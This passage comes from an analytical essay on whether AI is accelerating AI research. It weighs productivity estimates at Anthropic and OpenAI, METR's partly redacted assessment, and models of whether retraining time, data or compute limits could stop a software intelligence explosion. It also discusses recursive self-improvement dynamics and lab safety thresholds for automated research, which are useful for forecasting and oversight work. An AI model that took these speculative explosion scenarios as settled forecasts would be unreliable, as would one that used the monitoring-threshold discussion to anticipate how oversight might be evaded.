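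More code also takes longer to review. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading other people's changes, reading eight times as much would take a full working day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. It already has an automated reviewer check every proposed change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

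Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code output by Anthropic's staff implies for research as a whole. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and all research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the amount of both. Code output rose by more than that, so fixed proportions can't describe the staff's work unless much of the new code has little value.

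Kwa therefore used a model that lets researchers shift between coding and other work. If the two are equally important, producing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. This multiplier barely changes for other reasonable values of σ. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

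Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were not necessarily worth four years of the lab's most important research. METR (2026) makes this distinction by surveying AI users separately on how much faster they work and how much more valuable their work is. Extra tasks that are easy for AI can raise the speed estimate much more than the value estimate.

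Self-estimates have other problems. In a METR experiment from early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question behind the fourfold figure and how long people spent answering it.

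OpenAI tracks how long its agents run, and in mid-August 2026 its research staff logged 3.14 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Tunguz (2026) points out in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that a single agent running around the clock would log three workdays a day. An agent that spends the night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends it making a discovery. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure doesn't measure productivity. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks.

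The company's November update gives a better idea of where those bottlenecks are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. If a researcher divided the day equally between these three kinds of work, and agents instantly did every task they could complete, half the work would remain. The researcher would be less than twice as fast, because finding out which tasks had failed would also take time.

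### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview had actually made labour about 1.6 times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that this would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because progress also needs computation. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt himself forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

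Kwa uses a formula based on another of Greenblatt's arguments:

speedup of research and development = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computation)^0.45

With computation fixed, labour has to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. At that rate, Kwa's productivity figure of 2.8 would make the pace 1.8 times as fast, and Greenblatt's 1.6 would make it 1.3 times as fast. Todd's conversion from 1.6 to 1.2 implies a lower exponent, about 0.39 rather than 0.55. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double its pace, which also implies a lower exponent, below 0.5.

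In practice, Kwa estimates, computation grows about threefold a year. By this formula, that growth multiplies the pace by 1.6 each year without any help from AI. But labs were adding chips before AI agents became useful, so this growth explains a new acceleration only if it has sped up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on overall pace. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on computation, staffing, AI use and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has roughly doubled.

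Scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Internal models also matter because, as Mowshowitz notes, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace.

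METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, which would mean AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

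In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate the gain in labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training computation and on better methods. If the two contributed equally before and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
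2. Better methods depend on labour and on computation for experiments. If these are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the required gain may be about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but self-reports of this kind have misled researchers before. It is also far above Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 times from the spring. If both figures are right, better models would have to explain the increase over about half a year.

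The result is sensitive to the starting figure. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps require methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to be about 3.2 times as productive. That is close to Kwa's estimate and to the March survey, so the public figures are more consistent with each other at 1.4 than at 2, although METR also had evidence that isn't public.

Cotra's second step also assumes that σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research output, so methods could not improve three times as fast without more computation for experiments. A true doubling of overall progress would therefore be evidence against a σ that low, unless AI had also greatly reduced the computation that experiments need or Anthropic had sharply increased the computation available for them.

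Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says METR saw key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but couldn't describe them. An outsider would need much the same information to replace the imaginary 180-day cycle with a real one.

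*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public can't verify this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between capabilities and safety partway through.

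Whether the figure is slightly under or slightly over 2 matters in practice. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when capabilities progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. In its public August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

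METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

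### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. Lambert, who writes about training language models, says recursive self-improvement requires that models keep producing better models, that each round bring larger gains than the last, and that the loop stay efficient as it runs. Lambert expects adding agents and computation to increase repetition and waste.

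One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow part of the research. An agent can lower a single test loss, but a better loss doesn't always make a model more useful. Good researchers have to make many improvements work together in one model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging other abilities. Cura 1T had this problem on a small scale when its combined model scored below the best specialist model on health records.

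Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which every advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is a stronger claim than Amdahl's law, in which the slow stages stay the same length while research speeds up. With a complexity brake, each advance takes more research than the last, so faster researchers may do more work without reaching the next advance any sooner.

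Anthropic answers a similar objection by arguing that most progress doesn't need rare insights. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Even if people always had to choose the direction, each of them could direct far more work than before. On this view, friction reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. If a new model could double the pace of research but friction removed 40% of that improvement, research would still be 1.6 times as fast.

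Anthropic also has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked different models to suggest the next step from the same point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, but that is less likely to explain the rise between models. The test covers only single steps, though, and Lambert's main worry is about combining many results.

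METR's assessment, published eight months after Lambert's essay, is the strongest evidence against the prediction of steady progress. But its figures cover well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expects AI to do well, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader abilities. A single doubling of the pace would also fit Lambert's forecast if progress then held steady at the new rate, but the forecast would be wrong if the pace rose again with each new generation of models.

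## Whether retraining time can stop progress from accelerating

To keep progress accelerating, a lab usually has to train better models, which takes time. In Forethought's March 2025 note on retraining, Tom Davidson asked whether this delay could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do all AI research and progress speeds up without any new chips. "Software" here covers everything except chips, and it doubles, roughly, when the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

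### One extra doubling

Davidson estimates that, once AI does all the research, software's efficiency has to double about five times before its rate of improvement doubles. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient, so the acceleration would be gradual.

That estimate leaves out training time. Suppose a lab first improves its software and then trains a new model. To go through the cycle in half the time, it has to halve both steps. Five doublings halve the research step. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given capability, the lab can train a better model in the usual time or an equally good one in half the time. Halving the training step therefore takes a sixth doubling, which shortens the run without making the model more capable.

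How much this matters depends on N, the number of software doublings it takes for the pace of progress to double without retraining. Without retraining, each software doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Months until the pace has doubled, without retraining | With retraining | Added time |
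|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 71% |

One more doubling adds 20% to a requirement of five doublings, but 100% to a requirement of one. Retraining therefore most slows the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest, though progress still accelerates in every row.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the extra doubling to a larger simulation and ran it many times with different assumptions. The results hardly changed. The chance of at least three years of progress, at recent rates, happening in one year was 56% without retraining and 57% with it. For ten years of progress in one year, the chances were 17% and 19%.

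Their choice of parameters helps explain this. In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and p measures the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. With their median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, software has to double 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling makes little difference. They still give five as a rough median for N. Even with the most explosive values they allow, N is about 2.3. Retraining also softens slowdowns in their model, because a lab can train for longer when progress is slower.

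### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's other model is much less reassuring. It starts just after a lab has used 10²⁹ operations over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. In the version without retraining, the lab uses all the chips from that training run for research, and every improvement takes effect at once. In the version with retraining, it uses half the chips for research and half to keep training the system, which becomes more productive only as this training accumulates. Software initially improves about ten times as fast as in early 2025.

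With retraining, progress starts slowly because early gains are small relative to the 100 days of training already done. Davidson measures effective training, which is the number of operations weighted by the efficiency of the methods used. The total grows only 1.6-fold by day 60 and 2.5-fold by day 100. His table gives a 13-fold rise by day 200, but his text gives 100-fold.

Progress then speeds up until capability reaches infinity. Davidson doesn't expect this to happen, but the date on which it would happen is a way to compare the two versions.

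| N | First doubling of software (months) | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day run | With retraining, after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson's main example is the row for N = 3, where retraining lengthens 5 months to 16. The row for 4.3 is closer to his own median of five, and retraining lengthens its 8 months to 27. Nearly all of the difference between the bottom row and the row above comes from the bottom row starting about twice as fast, rather than from its very high returns to research. Without retraining, the two rows take almost equally long when measured in multiples of their first doubling time (2.6 and 2.7).

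Davidson concludes from these results that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or labs can make large gains without retraining.

### Why one model adds 20% and the other triples the time

The two models differ in what happens before AI takes over the research. In the extra-doubling argument, runs get shorter as research gets faster. If the pace had already risen tenfold, a 100-day run would have shrunk to ten days by the time the explosion began. In the spreadsheet, the pace is ten times higher but the last run still took 100 days. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is the better guide if full automation comes suddenly, and the extra-doubling argument if it comes gradually. The 30-day case falls in between.

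So far, the public evidence slightly favors the spreadsheet. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. On the gradual account, that should have cut a three-month run to about six weeks, but outsiders still estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. Those estimates are guesses, though, and Anthropic has not published the length of the smaller runs behind most of its 2026 models.

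### What the spreadsheet assumes

Part of the slowdown in the table comes from how the lab divides its chips. Giving research half the chips would double the time to infinity from 5 months to 10 even if every improvement still took effect at once, and 10 months is also the result after a 30-day run. The comparison isn't exact, because continued training adds computation that the version with immediate improvements lacks, but it suggests that sharing chips would slow a lab with short runs more than waiting would. After a 100-day run, the increase from 10 months to 16 is a better measure of the delay caused by waiting than the full increase from 5.

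In the spreadsheet, the lab also keeps everything the old model has learned and applies better methods to new training. As DeepSeek's models showed, reusing old training works for many improvements but not for a new tokenizer or a thorough redesign. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the earlier estimates of the shortest possible run, made a version of the spreadsheet in which every model starts from scratch, but Davidson's note gives no results from it.

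Starting from scratch would be slower, according to the spreadsheet's figures. By day 60, each operation is worth four of the original ones, so a new model started then needs 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations to match the old one. Half the chips can do that in 50 days, so the new model would catch up to that level on day 110. By then, the continued model would already have passed 2.5 times the original amount of training.

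Other assumptions make retraining look slower than it would be. The extra-doubling argument assumes that research and training happen one after the other, but labs do both at once. Both models also leave out better scaffolds, more efficient ways of running a finished model and perhaps fine-tuning, all of which take effect without a new base model. The figures of 5 and 16 months for N = 3 are therefore better read as rough bounds, and the true figure depends on how much of the progress needs new pretraining.

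A lab can use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs only while it can divide the smaller job among its chips. Based on the earlier H100 estimates, a lab using batches of 17 million tokens could halve a 100-day run of 10²⁹ operations about twice before much of its hardware sat idle. Larger batches or faster links would allow more halvings.

The spreadsheet sets no limit on efficiency either. Davidson and Houlden add one by lowering r a little with each doubling, until it reaches zero after software has become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. They still give about a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, but only about a 20% chance of ten years' progress. They say their estimate of the distance to the limit is largely guesswork.

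### If runs stop getting shorter

At some point a lab will probably be unable to shorten its runs any further. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out what follows if there is a fixed delay, D, between finding an improvement and using it. Their equation for the growth of software quality, A, is

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1 − β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

The AI that existed a time D ago does the research, while the difficulty of the next improvement depends on the latest software. λ measures how strongly research output rises with labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c and k are constants. The ratio λ/β corresponds to r.

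If r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date when there is no delay, but never does when there is a fixed delay, however short. Growth still accelerates with a delay, because in the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in every period D. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved tenfold would reach a hundredfold improvement about 6.4 months later and a ten-thousandfold improvement about 6.4 months after that. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

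Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar result by counting cycles. Only finitely many cycles of a fixed length fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite in that time. But if each cycle adds the square of current capability, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four cycles of equal length.

If each cycle instead multiplies capability by the same factor, growth stops accelerating once the cycles stop shortening. The paper calls this quite plausible. Growth would speed up while cycles got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

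A minimum run length can therefore end the acceleration, provided the gain from each run has also stopped growing. Progress would then be steady but could still be very fast. If each cycle brings a 50% gain, shortening the cycle from 180 days to a minimum of 30 would raise a lab's yearly improvement from 2.3-fold to about 140-fold.

### Data as a separate brake

A new training run also needs data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of text is a minor problem, because better software lets developers get the same capability from less computation and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. The paper describes two other problems as more serious.

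One is data quality. Labs now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill. They filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations and build reinforcement learning tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the best people, there is no better human work to learn from, so the AI has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer.

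The other is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next run would teach the method poorly, because models need far more examples than people do. The lab would first have to generate many varied examples, which adds work to the cycle.

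Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose successive steps would take 90, 60 and 40 days. If data problems make each one 50% longer, they take 135, 90 and 60 days, and each is still shorter than the last. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. The author adds that the effect may be small, because training data has already approached the best human quality in many areas, plausibly without a slowdown.

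The argument depends on the added difficulty staying constant. In this example, if the added difficulty grew by half with every step, it would cancel the acceleration completely. Forethought gives reasons to expect one-off slowdowns, but nobody has trained models far enough beyond human data to test this.

The essay briefly raises a stronger threat to acceleration. Some new methods work better with more training computation, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If half of recent progress in algorithms depended on larger runs, r would be half as large with a fixed number of chips. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Such methods would also make shorter runs less attractive, because a run with fewer operations benefits less from them.

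### What researchers expect

Toner and colleagues write that participants in a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate at all. Their report describes four possibilities.

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. Faster progress soon overcomes each obstacle.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more of the research, but each advance needs so much more effort that capabilities level off early.
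- Under Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole, and people stay closely involved.
- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar division in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

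Participants named computation as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Field and colleagues do not list training time among the constraints, and the workshop report does not list it among the bottlenecks, though limits on computation would affect training time. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from generating good ideas, and often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate.

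Company researchers see unreleased models and remember earlier objections that proved wrong. They also chose to join companies that need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

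### Observations that would tell the possibilities apart

Toner and colleagues warn that evidence may not settle the dispute in advance, because both sides can explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed the models' software tools. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on a computer-use benchmark suggests that this obstacle was temporary, but sceptics can reply that harder ones are still to come.

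Some of the milestones researchers proposed are also weak tests. Researchers mentioned coding ability most often, in eight interviews, but AI could write nearly all of a lab's code in any of the four scenarios. One doctoral student suggested a more demanding milestone, in which AI proposes a new approach to post-training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. METR's assessment suggests that AI at Anthropic had not reached this milestone by October 2026.

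The four scenarios differ more clearly over several generations of models. The workshop report describes the human role in each, and the table's other two columns are inferences from its descriptions.

| Scenario | Work left for people | Gain from each new model | Time between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Shrinks towards nothing | Stays large or grows | Shrinks, or stays fixed while gains grow |
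| Fizzle | Shrinks | Shrinks despite much more AI labour | May shrink for a while |
| Amdahl's law | The same few tasks, which take up more and more of the cycle | Roughly steady | Stops shrinking |
| Expanding pie | New tasks keep appearing | Can stay large | Can keep shrinking |

A few quick releases wouldn't be enough to choose between the rows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and that a delay in the loop affects how soon an observer can recognise that it is self-sustaining.

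Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer needs to see to distinguish accelerating from steady progress with a 5% error rate. When improvements are small, this is about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate at which ideas arrive. With their example parameters, if each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer needs about 130 of them, and 60% of the expected time to the explosion remains. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs eight or nine, and only about a tenth of the time remains. Real observers would do worse, because they don't see every improvement or know the original rate. Tracking small, frequent improvements inside a lab would therefore give much earlier warning than tracking a few major releases.

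Better measurements of r would help too. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that current estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and calls for targeted experiments. A reply suggests studying the barriers directly, for example by measuring how quickly AI systems are getting better at learning from little data and at applying what they learn to new situations.

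Outsiders would need to know how long each run took and how much it raised research productivity to judge the effect of retraining itself. If successive 60-day runs multiplied research productivity by 1.5, 1.7 and then 2, progress would be accelerating despite retraining. If each run instead multiplied it by 1.5, and the lab could no longer shorten the runs, retraining would have stopped the acceleration.
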